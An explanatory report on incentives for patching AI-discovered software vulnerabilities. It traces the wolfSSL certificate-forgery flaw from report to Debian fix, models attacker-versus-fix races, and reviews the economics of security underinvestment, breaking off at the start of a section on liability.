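# Incentives for getting AI-found software vulnerabilities fixed before attackers use them

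## From software flaw to deployed fix: the stages and the people involved

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a defect in a program that lets someone do what the system's owner did not permit, such as reading private files or impersonating a trusted website. An exploit is working code, or a method, that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. Software makers respond with a patch, a change to the code that removes the defect, but a patch protects a computer only after somebody installs it. Different people carry out the steps from discovery to installation, at their own cost and for their own reasons, and AI has recently made discovery much cheaper than the other steps.

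A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix exists yet. An n-day is one that is already public or fixed but still present on machines that nobody has updated. The exposure window is the time during which an attacker who knows of a flaw can use it against unpatched systems. It often lasts long after the software maker has released a fix.

### One flaw and its dates

wolfSSL is an open-source cryptography library, which means ready-made code that anyone may read and that other programs build in to encrypt their connections. A company of the same name maintains it. About 5 billion devices and apps use the library, by the figure in Hackread's *wolfSSL Vulnerability Hits IoT, Routers and Military Systems, Update to 5.9.1 Now*. In March 2026 researchers at the AI company Anthropic, using its model Claude Mythos Preview, found that the library could accept forged certificates, the digital documents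 by which a website proves whose it is. With a forged certificate an attacker could have run a fake bank site that looked perfectly legitimate to visitors, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The flaw now has the identifier CVE-2026-5194.

This flaw's history is unusually well documented. The dates below come from Anthropic's public entry for the finding, *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*; MITRE's official vulnerability record, *wolfSSL ECDSA Certificate Verification* (2026); and the package log *News for package wolfssl* from Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system.

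| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Anthropic reported the flaw and wolfSSL acknowledged it | 0 |
| 30 March | wolfSSL reserved a CVE number | 4 |
| 8 April | wolfSSL released the patch, in version 5.9.1 | 13 |
| 9 April | wolfSSL published the CVE record | 14 |
| 22 April | Debian's development branch received the fix | 27 |
| 2 June | Anthropic published the technical details | 68 |
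| 13 July | Debian's previous stable release received the fix | 109 |
| 17 July | The fix entered the queue for Debian's current stable release | 113 |

### Discovery and confirmation

wolfSSL was not a neglected project. Its staff review one another's code, outside experts audit it, and automated tools bombard it with malformed input to see what breaks. The company also spends thousands of dollars a month on testing with AI models, and none of them found what Mythos Preview did, wolfSSL wrote afterwards.

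Two other scans with the same model give a rough idea of what such a search costs. Anthropic put the cost at under $20,000 for a thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and roughly $10,000 for FFmpeg, a video-processing library, according to the Internet Governance Project, a policy research group. The OpenBSD scan produced several dozen findings, so each cost perhaps a few hundred dollars in computing.

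In return, the finder usually gets credit. The official record of the wolfSSL flaw lists Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic as its finder, and wolfSSL publicly thanked Carlini and other people and firms that had reported bugs. Such credit can help an independent researcher get work, and it also advertises an AI company's model.

A finding is only a candidate until someone confirms it. Anthropic's security team confirmed the wolfSSL flaw. For many other findings, the company uses one of six outside security firms, whose staff reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and write a report for the people who must fix it. Anthropic (2026) describes this human review as the step that limits the pace of its programme. A finder can skip the review, but then whoever receives the report has to do the same work.

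### The parties who may receive a flaw

After confirming a flaw, the finder has to decide whom to tell. The obvious choice is the software maker, the company that sells or publishes the program and can change it. In open-source software, the equivalent is a maintainer, the person or team who decides what goes into the project. Many maintainers are volunteers, for whom a report means more work and usually no income.

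Some makers and sponsors run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for valid reports. They often hire a bounty platform, a firm that receives the reports and checks them before passing them on. The Internet Governance Project describes the resulting division of labour, in which the researcher finds the flaw, the platform checks the report, and the maker patches the software.

Other recipients want the flaw to stay unpatched. Exploit brokers buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments, for offensive use. An exploit loses much of its value once a patch is out, so brokers and their customers both have a reason to keep the flaw secret. Criminals want flaws for theft and extortion, and can either buy them or find their own. A government can want a flaw both fixed and left open, because its intelligence service may want to use a flaw that another of its agencies wants fixed.

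The last party is the user, any person or organisation that runs the software. Users bear most of the harm from an attack but rarely hear of a flaw before a patch exists. A finder could tell them immediately by publishing the full details of the flaw. Some users could then switch off the vulnerable feature, but attackers would learn of the flaw the same day.

Anthropic chose coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it once a fix is out or a deadline, by convention 90 days, has passed. It could have chosen otherwise, since a broker would also have been interested in the flaw.

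### Triage, patch and release

The recipient first triages the report, checking whether it is real, new and serious enough to act on. wolfSSL, a company with paying customers, acknowledged Anthropic's report on the day it arrived. It would presumably lose customers if it left holes in its security product open. Volunteer projects are in a weaker position. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

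Then someone has to write the patch, and someone else should review it. wolfSSL says its average time from report to fix is 36 hours, but 13 days passed before users could download this one. The difference is probably due in part to the company releasing fixes in bundles, which it has to test as a whole. Version 5.9.1 fixed 22 recorded vulnerabilities, eight of them from Anthropic's findings, according to wolfSSL's announcement.

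AI can draft patches too, although review remains slow. The Internet Governance Project reports that when Team Atlanta, which won a US government contest in automated bug repair, evaluated AI-written patches, around 20% of those from even the best AI configuration were incorrect despite passing every automated check. Some removed the symptom but left the cause in place, others changed the program's intended behavior, and only a person who knew the code well could tell. A faulty patch in a library like wolfSSL could break connections on many devices, so maintainers have good reason to review each patch before accepting it. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by 2 November 2026, it knew of patches for 629.

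Releasing a fix includes telling people about it. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is an entry in a shared public catalogue. It gives a flaw a number so that everyone can be sure they mean the same one, and it lists the affected versions, a severity score out of 10 and usually a link to the patch. Many software makers issue these numbers for their own products. wolfSSL did so here and scored the flaw 9.3, which is in the "critical" band.

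Others then publicized the fixes. On 13 April, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *wolfSSL security advisory (AV26-344)* (2026) urged users to update. The next day, Solar Designer (2026), in *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes*, posted the list of fixes to a public open-source security mailing list.

Attackers also read these announcements. In open-source software the patch is public and shows where the defect was. The flaw was therefore an n-day from 8 April, and every machine still running an older version was easier to attack than it had been the week before. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had recorded no known exploitation as of 21 April, which is reassuring but covers less than two weeks of the window.

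### Installation

People usually get a library as part of something else, such as an operating system or a router, so each firm or project that bundles the library has to work out whether its own product is at risk. This takes time even when there is nothing to fix. Red Hat, which sells Linux systems to businesses, investigated its packages of the database MariaDB and found that they were safe because they use a different cryptography library (Red Hat, *CVE-2026-5194*).

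Debian had more to do. Its development branch takes new versions as they appear and had the fix two weeks after release. Its stable releases keep older versions to keep behavior consistent for users, so a developer has to rework each fix to suit the old code. Debian's *Accepted wolfssl 5.7.2-0.1+deb13u2 (source) into proposed-updates* (2026) lists 15 such reworked fixes in the package for the current stable release. That package entered the queue for proposed updates 100 days after wolfSSL published the patch. In August, Debian's status page, *CVE-2026-5194*, still listed that release as vulnerable.

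On the same page, Debian's developers labelled the flaw a "minor issue", though wolfSSL had called it critical. Neither was necessarily wrong, because a severity score has to cover the worst use anyone might make of a library, whereas a distributor can consider how its own users are likely to run it. But the label affects which fixes developers work on first, so a fix with a low label comes later.

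Some customers had to do more than install the new version. wolfSSL sells builds certified under FIPS, a set of US government standards for cryptography. According to wolfSSL's *Guidance for FIPS Customers* (2026), customers whose own programs called one of the library's functions directly might stay exposed until they added a small check to their code. Someone at each of those customers had to read the notice, search the code and ship an update.

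At this stage, an operator has to test the update, accept downtime and risk the update breaking something. These burdens are immediate, but the benefit is an attack that doesn't happen, so nobody will notice it.

### What AI changed between 2024 and 2026

Before 2024, people found most flaws by reading code or steering automated testing tools, both of which took considerable effort. wolfSSL (2026), in a history of its own inbox, dates the first change to early 2024, when open-source maintainers began to receive AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. This "slop" peaked around the middle of 2025 and mainly exhausted the people who had to read it. Reports of real flaws began to arrive that autumn. wolfSSL listed 8 vulnerabilities in release 5.8.4, 15 in the next release in early spring 2026, and 22 in version 5.9.1. On 7 April 2026, the day before version 5.9.1 came out, Anthropic announced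 Claude Mythos Preview. It judged the model too capable of attack for general release and instead gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme's partners reported more than ten thousand serious flaws in its first weeks.

The public catalogue grew accordingly. On 13 November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVE records for the year, and the next morning another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searching, but only about 0.5% of the records to Anthropic, so one company's programme cannot explain it. Not all of the growth is new discovery, since more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, according to the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock. VulnCheck also finds that the share of flaws attackers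 exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which means the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled along with the total. Google's analysts, who use a much narrower count, recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). They attribute the rise mainly to faster attacks on high-risk flaws rather than to a flood of new zero-days, and think attackers may find AI more useful for studying published patches than for finding new flaws.

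If that is right, an uninstalled patch may be worth more to an attacker than it was two years ago, and paying for more discoveries will not help by itself. The wolfSSL flaw had a finder who wanted it fixed and a maker with the staff to fix it, yet some users were still waiting for the fix after four months. Other flaws start with a finder who needs the money or a maintainer who has one free evening a week. Money and rules can influence any of these people: a bounty for the finder, wages for the maintainer, a deadline for the maker, or liability for the firm that does not update. Which payments, subsidies and rules get a flaw fixed and the fix deployed before attackers use it?

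## When finding a flaw first makes people safer

The wolfSSL flaw might have gone unnoticed for years if Anthropic had not looked for it, and the patch that fixed it also revealed it to attackers. Reporting a flaw makes people safer if attackers would soon have found it anyway and users install the fix quickly, but it can do harm if attackers would never have found it and many users never update.

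### The race between attackers and the fix

Suppose a defender has just reported a flaw privately. Attackers don't know about it, but some of them are searching the same software and find any given flaw at an average rate of *a* per year. The fix reaches a given machine at an average rate of *f* per year, so the average wait for it is 1/*f* years. If both rates are constant, the chance that neither event has happened by time *t* is e^(−(*a*+*f*)*t*). Multiplying this by *a*, the attackers' chance of success per unit of time, and adding up over all future time gives

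P(attackers first) = *a* / (*a* + *f*)

With *a* = 0.06, attackers find about 6% of such flaws in a year. If fixes take six months on average, *f* = 2, and attackers find 0.06/2.06, or about 3%, of the flaws before they are fixed. If *a* = 1, attackers take a year on average to find a flaw, and they find a third of the flaws before they are fixed. Halving the mean fix time to three months doubles *f* to 4 and cuts that share to 20%.

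Real fixes do not arrive at a constant rate, but assuming that they do has only a modest effect on the results. If every fix took exactly six months, attackers with *a* = 1 would win 39% of races instead of 33%, and attackers with *a* = 0.06 would still win about 3%. A more serious problem is that an average fix rate does not show which machines are never updated. For those machines *f* is zero, and attackers eventually win.

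The formula also assumes that attackers learn nothing from the repair. If the report leaks on the first day, they can skip finding the flaw and start building an attack. If that takes three months on average, their rate is 4 per year. A fix that takes six months on average has a rate of 2 per year, so attackers would now finish first 4/(4+2) of the time, or 67%.

An ordinary patch reveals the same information, but later. Attackers search at the old rate of 0.06 until the patch is released, then at a rate of 4 once they can compare the old code with the new. If release takes three months on average and installation another three, attackers win 1.5% of the time before release and about 51% of the time overall. Halving the time to release lowers the overall figure only to 50%, while halving the installation time lowers it to 34%. So when a patch reveals the flaw, nearly all the benefit of extra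 speed comes from faster installation. These figures apply only to flaws that attackers want, and attackers ignore most flaws.

### Rescorla's argument that finding flaws may not help

If patches help attackers this much, leaving some flaws alone might be better. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), the security engineer Eric Rescorla worked out this argument in detail.

Rescorla compares two histories of the same flaw. In one, a well-meaning finder reports it, the maker publishes a fix, and attacks begin on the day of publication. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. In the other, an attacker finds the flaw first and exploits it privately, at a cost of C_priv, until somebody notices. The public phase then follows as before. A finder who stays silent causes no harm unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw, which happens with probability *p*. Reporting therefore reduces the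 expected cost of attacks only if

*p* × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

*p* has to exceed 50% if the private phase does as much damage as the public one, and 80% if it does a quarter as much. Rescorla expected the private phase to be less harmful, because few attackers know of the flaw and heavy use would attract attention.

The rest of the argument depends on three claims. One is that software contains a great many flaws. Rescorla examined four operating systems of the period, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no clear decline in the rate at which people discovered their flaws. That rate should have fallen if finders had been substantially reducing the number of flaws left to find. Even an analysis of 1,391 flaws that was biased towards finding a decline gave a half-life of about 2.5 years, meaning that half of the flaws were still undiscovered after that time.

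Another claim is that rediscovery is rare. Rescorla assumed that researchers find flaws in random order, so two people searching a large pool will seldom find the same one. The remaining claim is that users patch slowly. Many machines stayed vulnerable for months after a fix came out, which kept C_pub high.

Rescorla also considered the case in which someone eventually finds every flaw. Reporting a flaw now then brings the damage forward, and people generally prefer damage to come later. With a discount rate of 3% a year, discovery by an attacker would have to cause about 12% more damage than discovery by a defender for reporting to be worthwhile, and Rescorla doubted that the difference was that large.

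The paper concludes that the evidence did not justify the effort going into finding flaws, though it does not call the search useless. It suggests moving some of that effort to user education and better technology for responding to flaws. It also acknowledges that automatic updates would lower C_pub and make disclosure more attractive.

The random order is the weakest of these assumptions. In 2004, another participant on a mailing list objected that experience showed the opposite, and Rescorla replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. The half-life of 2.5 years also supports the argument less than it seems to, because it implies that a given flaw has about a 24% chance of being found each year. Rescorla's conclusion depends more on slow patching than on rare rediscovery.

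Andy Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, replied the same year with better data on both points. Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 named a finder for 182 flaws. Ozment checked published reports, wrote to the finders, and found that 14 of the flaws (7.7%) had each been reported independently by two or three parties. This is probably an undercount. Nobody had a reason to report a flaw again once Microsoft had published a patch, so the data could include only rediscoveries made while the company was working on the fix.

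Ozment also traced 39 flaws in the operating system OpenBSD through its code history. Two statistical models fitted the data, and in both, the number of remaining flaws was falling. A larger study by Ozment and Stuart Schechter later found that flaws in the old code were also declining, but more slowly.

Ozment's reply disproves the claim that rediscovery is negligible, but the rediscovery rate it found, 7.7%, is far below the 50% or 80% that Rescorla's inequality may require. Everyone in Ozment's data had reported their finds to Microsoft, so the figure includes no attackers.

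### How often two parties find the same flaw

Two larger studies appeared in 2017. In one, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, studied about 200 zero-day exploits obtained from a private group that had developed them for its own use. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* defines the "collision rate" as the percentage of flaws that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. The researchers looked for signs that each flaw had become public and found that 5.7% had within a year and fewer than 1% within 90 days, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. The rate of 0.06 in the worked example is the one-year figure, rounded. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average.

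An adversary who found the same flaw would have kept quiet about it, so the RAND figure probably understates how often adversaries find the same flaws, which matters most. Flashpoint, a security intelligence firm, also objects that the researchers would usually not have known when the second party found the flaw.

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the cryptography library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 3.5% in OpenSSL (2 of 57 flaws), 10.8% in Chrome (195 of 1,798) and 21.9% in Android (77 of 352). More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the first report. They lowered some of their first estimates after learning that Google's automated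 testing had produced some of the duplicates by itself.

This study is also limited, because it covers only people who report flaws. Its higher rates may also reflect popular products with active bounties, where many people are searching at once. Still, the clustering in time is hard to explain if people find flaws in a random order. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years, and then a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other.

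AI could increase this clustering, because many parties now search with the same few models. Akrites, a Linux Foundation programme that coordinates open-source repairs, warns that five people can report the same flaw in a popular library in five different ways within a week (quoted by David Wheeler on a security mailing list, 2026). In Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws, the number of entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September 2026 to 1,670 two months later, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck attributes the rise to other people finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the jump does not show when the rediscoveries happened. Duplicates also make up only 4.4% of all findings.

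Controlled tests give a better idea of the overlap. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten cheap models could find 95 flaws that an AI system from the researchers' company, AISLE, had already found in real projects. The best model found 65 in four attempts, and the ten together found 85. When the models also received a short briefing on the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11. The researchers had told the models which files to examine, which makes the task much easier than searching a whole project.

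Such overlap depends heavily on the code. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test on small JavaScript programs, 85% of the known flaws that a model found turned up in all five identical runs. On the real projects in HoF-Bench, most models that found a given flaw did so in only some of their four attempts. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

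The overlap was also limited when models searched large systems without hints. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on twelve core Windows components, without source code, and found 146 previously unknown flaws. They checked 110 cases in which one model had found such a flaw. In 77 of them, another model had already inspected the same function after a similar amount of work but never reported a flaw there. Even a careful search with one strong model therefore leaves many flaws for others to find.

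Together, the tests suggest that *a* varies between flaws. It is probably high for shallow flaws in web applications, which almost any model can find, but may still be low for deep flaws in C code or an operating system. A flaw that a defender has just found is also more likely than average to be easy to find, so attackers may find it sooner than the average for all flaws would suggest.

### What a higher rediscovery rate changes

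The table applies the race formula to three rates. The lowest is RAND's, the middle one is roughly the Android rate from Herr and colleagues, and the highest is a guess at the rate similar AI tools might produce for easy flaws. The last column is for a government or exploit broker that keeps a flaw secret. The chance that no one else has found the flaw after *T* years is e^(−*aT*).

| Rate at which others find the flaw, per year | Attackers beat a six-month fix | Attackers beat a three-month fix | Still secret after three years |
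|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 3% | 1.5% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 11% | 6% | 47% |
| 1 | 33% | 20% | 5% |

Halving the fix time saves people from an attack in about 1 case in 70 at the lowest rediscovery rate and about 1 in 8 at the highest. At the highest rate, keeping the flaw secret is also a poor choice, because the holder can expect to be the only one who knows about it for a year instead of nearly 17. During that time, the holder's own citizens or customers also run the vulnerable software. In Rescorla's inequality, *p* approaches 1 for a flaw that attackers would soon find anyway, so reporting it is worthwhile even if the private phase does only moderate damage.

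Cutting the time to fix a flaw from six months to three helps most when attackers need about four months, lowering their chance of beating the fix by about 17 percentage points. The benefit is smaller when attackers are much faster. If they need only one month, they beat the six-month fix 86% of the time and the three-month fix 75% of the time. Defenders would then have to fix the flaw within weeks to be more likely to finish first.

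### How many flaws attackers use, and how soon

Finding a flaw before attackers do matters only if somebody would exploit it, and such flaws are a small minority. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVE records published in those months. Many of the 495 were published in earlier years, so 1.4% is not the share of the new flaws that were exploited. The share for a single year's flaws is similar, though. Attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws published in 2025 by the end of that year, according to VulnCheck (2026). Both figures leave out attacks that nobody noticed, and the recent ones will grow as evidence comes in.

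The ratio of exploited to published flaws peaked at 2.7% in late 2023 and has since fallen because the number of published flaws grew quickly. In the first half of 2026, publications rose 45% from the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose only 10%. By June, exploited flaws had not doubled along with the catalogue of published flaws.

For exploited flaws, VulnCheck counts the days from when the CVE record is published to the earliest evidence of exploitation. The publication date is a proxy for when defenders learn of the flaw. The median gap fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The share of these flaws with evidence of exploitation on or before publication day also fell, from 29% to 23%.

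These dates suggest that attackers first used about three quarters of the exploited flaws after publication, when installing fixes faster could often have stopped them. The true share is probably lower, because attacks may go unnoticed for months and some of these flaws were zero-days when attackers began using them.

It is less clear whether attacks are speeding up overall. VulnCheck counted about 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, nearly the same as in its comparison periods for 2024 and 2025. But among newly disclosed flaws with a severity score of 7 or more, the security firm Rapid7 (2026) found that the number with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. The median of 80 days covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it is a poor guide to the risk from a typical new flaw.

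### Whether hunters and attackers look for the same flaws

Finding a flaw prevents no attacks if no attacker would have used it. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, bases the value of a report on the chance that attackers would have exploited the flaw before another well-meaning finder reported it. If another such finder would have reported the flaw a week later, the first report gives defenders only one extra week to fix it.

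There are good reasons to expect different groups to look for different flaws. Herr and colleagues point out that an intelligence agency can combine several minor flaws into one working exploit, while a less skilled group has to wait for a flaw that gives access by itself. The RAND researchers suggested that private exploit developers may look for other kinds of flaws than people who intend to report them. Direct evidence is scarce. When a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked attack tools of the US National Security Agency, the leak included five serious flaws. Someone else had already found and used one of them, and the software's maker had patched it. Herr and colleagues rightly warn against estimating a rate of rediscovery from so few cases.

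The 2026 figures don't clearly show whether finding flaws first has made people safer. Content management systems, the programs that run many websites, accounted for a third of the flaws newly added to VulnCheck's exploited list, many of them in add-ons for WordPress. A programme that scans only cryptography libraries will miss these. Attackers have exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that people found with AI help, or 1.3%, close to the ratio for all flaws. They have exploited two of the 442 that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. A low number could mean that attackers never wanted these flaws, or that the fixes arrived in time. Nobody can tell which without knowing what attackers would have found by themselves.

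### Three tests for a scheme

Any payment, subsidy or rule can be judged by its effect on these races.

If defenders find flaws at rate *d* and attackers at rate *a*, defenders find a given flaw first with probability *d*/(*a* + *d*), so a tool improves their chance only if it raises *d* relative to *a*. A tool that triples both rates leaves this chance unchanged and makes attackers more likely to find the flaw before it is fixed. If tripling brings *a* to 0.18 and a fix takes six months, that likelihood rises from 3% to 8%. Defenders benefit from getting a tool before attackers do, or from searching where attackers are also likely to look. They are worse off when a rule burdens only honest researchers, as in the model of bounty rules in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026).

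One test of an incentive scheme is whether it shortens the time between the report of a flaw and a working fix on users' machines. A scheme that produces more reports can fail this test even if every report is correct, because each one takes time that a maintainer could have spent on another fix.

Incentives to fix a flaw should avoid informing attackers about it. Every additional person who hears of an unpatched flaw might leak it, and a patch gives attackers a head start if users are slow to install it. Avoiding this can conflict with the need for speed. A publication deadline pushes a software maker to work faster, but if the maker misses it, attackers get the details before users have a patch.

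## Why software makers and users spend too little on security

How soon a vulnerability is fixed depends on when the software maker releases a patch and when users install it. Economists have argued since about 2000 that both makers and users spend less on this work than would be best for society, because each weighs its own costs against its own losses, and much of the harm from an attack falls on others.

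### Four reasons for underinvestment, and the objections

An externality is a cost that one party's decision imposes on others. A software maker that skips a month of testing saves a month's wages, but its users lose money or data if attackers later exploit the software. Software licences usually disclaim the maker's responsibility for such losses. Users who neglect security also impose costs on others, because attackers use hijacked computers to attack other computers.

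Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, compared American and British banks in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). When an American customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to refund the money unless it could prove the customer wrong. In Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which hardly anyone could do. British banks became careless and suffered more fraud, although they spent more on security than American banks did.

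The risk to their reputation gives software makers some reason to spend on security, but probably less than it used to. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal (2007) studied 147 announcements of software flaws and found that the maker's share price fell by about 0.6% on average, and by more if no patch was ready. For a large company, that is a lot of money. But news of flaws was rarer at the time of the study, and investors can hardly react to each of the CVE records published in 2026.

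Breaches usually cost the affected firm little. In *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016), Sasha Romanosky analysed more than 12,000 incidents and put the typical cost to the firm below $200,000, or about 0.4% of its annual revenue. That was about as much as such a firm spent on IT security in a year. On these figures, a manager who refuses to double the security budget is making a sensible business decision, so appeals to firms' self-interest probably won't raise spending much. The decision may still be bad for society, because a firm's accounts leave out harm to others, such as the weeks a customer spends recovering from identity theft.

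Buyers also have trouble telling secure software from insecure. George Akerlof described this kind of problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Suppose a town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones, or lemons, worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer who might get either will offer at most $1,500. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons remain and the price falls to $1,000. Anderson applied this to software in 2001, and with Tyler Moore in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006). A maker that spends more on security can't charge more for it if buyers can't see the difference.

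With software, unlike used cars, the seller often doesn't know the quality either. Buyers also have some clues, such as independent audits, and a bank can now afford to scan an open-source library with AI before adopting it. The number of published flaws is the most obvious clue, but it can mislead because it also rises when people search the code harder, as they did with wolfSSL. A buyer who preferred a rival library with fewer published flaws might choose one that nobody had examined.

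The third reason is early release. People want the program their colleagues use, and developers write add-ons for the most popular platform, so the first product to become popular often keeps the market. Anderson argued that makers therefore release early and leave security until they have won the market. Early release may still be good for users if they value the product and the maker can repair it cheaply later. In the model in Arora, Caulkins and Telang's *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), a monopolist releases software later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. This defence of early release depends on the maker's later patching, which is often slow.

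Finally, a shared open-source library is a public good. If one company pays to fix a flaw in it, competitors get the fix free, so each would rather wait for another to pay. One bad case involved FatFs, a small library for reading storage cards. Security cameras, drones, industrial controllers and cryptocurrency hardware wallets use it. In mid-2026 the security firm runZero disclosed seven flaws in FatFs, but the library's maintainer did not respond, so every manufacturer had to write its own patch, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the group disclose.io.

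Companies do sometimes pay for shared code. Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft and about 17 others founded Akrites, the Linux Foundation's repair programme. A company that depends heavily enough on a project can gain from fixing it even if everyone else benefits for free. Code like FatFs is most at risk because many firms use it but none depends on it enough to maintain it.

### How one party's effort affects the others

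The harm from free riding depends on how people's efforts combine. The economist Hal Varian compares three cases in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. In the total-effort case, security depends on the sum of everyone's work, like a city wall that many builders raise together. In the weakest-link case, it depends on whoever does least, because attackers climb the wall at its lowest point. In the best-shot case, it depends on whoever does most, as when a city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

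Suppose firms A and B rely on the same system. A breach would cost A $100,000 and B $50,000. The breach is certain if neither firm acts, and each unit of effort costs $8,000 and halves the chance. Acting alone, A would buy three units, because the third lowers its expected loss by $12,500 but a fourth would lower it by only $6,250. B, acting alone, would buy two.

| Case | What the firms do separately | Chance of a breach | What would be best for both together | Chance of a breach |
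|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | A buys 3 units, B none | 12.5% | 4 units in all | 6.25% |
| Weakest link | Each buys 2 units | 25% | 3 units each | 12.5% |
| Best shot | A buys 3 units, B none | 12.5% | 4 units by one firm | 6.25% |

In the total-effort case B buys nothing, because A has already bought more than B would have bought alone. In the weakest-link case A stops at two units, since a third would be wasted unless B bought one too. The firms might buy even fewer if each expects the other to buy few. The best-shot case can also turn out worse than the table shows. If B has already bought two units, A would have to buy three to lower the chance of a breach, which would cost $24,000 and save A only $12,500. A therefore buys none, and the chance of a breach stays at 25%.

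Varian finds that in the weakest-link case, identical firms can reach the best joint result without outside pressure. Firms may fall short of it when their stakes and costs are unequal, and the problem grows with the number of firms because a larger group is more likely to include one for which security is expensive.

Finding a particular flaw is a best-shot task, since one competent finder is enough. Searching a whole program is closer to a total-effort task, because different searches turn up different flaws. Writing a patch for a shared library is also a best-shot task, because one good patch can serve everybody. Installing patches is often a weakest-link task within a company's network, where one outdated machine may let an attacker in. Across the internet, installation is closer to total effort, since each patched machine leaves attackers one fewer to use. So far AI has helped most with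 discovery, where a single well-funded party can do the work for everyone, and much less with installation, where millions of people each have to act.

### How much a firm should spend for its own sake

Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, published in 2002, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of data if it counts only its own losses. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds without extra spending, and *S*(*z*, *v*) the chance after the firm spends *z* dollars. *L* is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that somebody attacks. The firm's net benefit is

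(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)) × *L* − *z*

and it should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

The model assumes that a system with no vulnerability stays that way, that the risk stays the same if the firm spends nothing, and that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, without ever removing it. Suppose *L* is $1 million and *v* is 40%, so the expected loss is $400,000. If spending $100,000 would halve the risk and spending $200,000 would cut it to a third of its original level, the firm does best to spend $100,000, because the second $100,000 would prevent only about $67,000 of expected losses.

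Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two families of curves relating security spending to risk, the best amount to spend is always below 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In the example, the limit is $147,000. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for other curves. It doesn't hold for all of them, although people often cite it as a general rule. Kjell Hausken found the first exceptions by changing the assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, then kept the original assumptions and constructed cases in which a firm should spend almost 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing a condition on the smoothness of the curve raised that share to nearly 100%.

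The figure can get so high when every dollar spent removes an equal share of the risk. Suppose that spending $390,000 in this way would eliminate an entire expected loss of $400,000. Each dollar would save slightly more than a dollar, so the firm should spend all $390,000. Installing a patch is more like this than like Gordon and Loeb's curves because it removes a particular flaw completely, so the 37% rule is a poor guide to a patching budget.

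The model also shows how externalities can lead a firm to underspend. If the same breach would cost the firm's customers another $3 million, the best level of spending for the firm and its customers combined is $300,000, which lowers the chance of a successful attack to 10%. The firm still prefers to spend $100,000 and accept a 20% chance.

Unlike the attackers in Gordon and Loeb's model, those in a further version of Varian's model respond to costs. If security is cheap for the defender relative to what is at stake, and attacking is expensive for the attacker, the attacker gives up and the defender needs to do only enough to keep deterring attacks. If attacking is relatively cheaper, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can, and the attacks still continue. AI that lowers the cost of attacks could move some firms abruptly from the first situation to the second.

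### Making the maker pay

A legislature or court can make the party that could have prevented an attack pay for the damage. Under strict liability, that party pays no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires.

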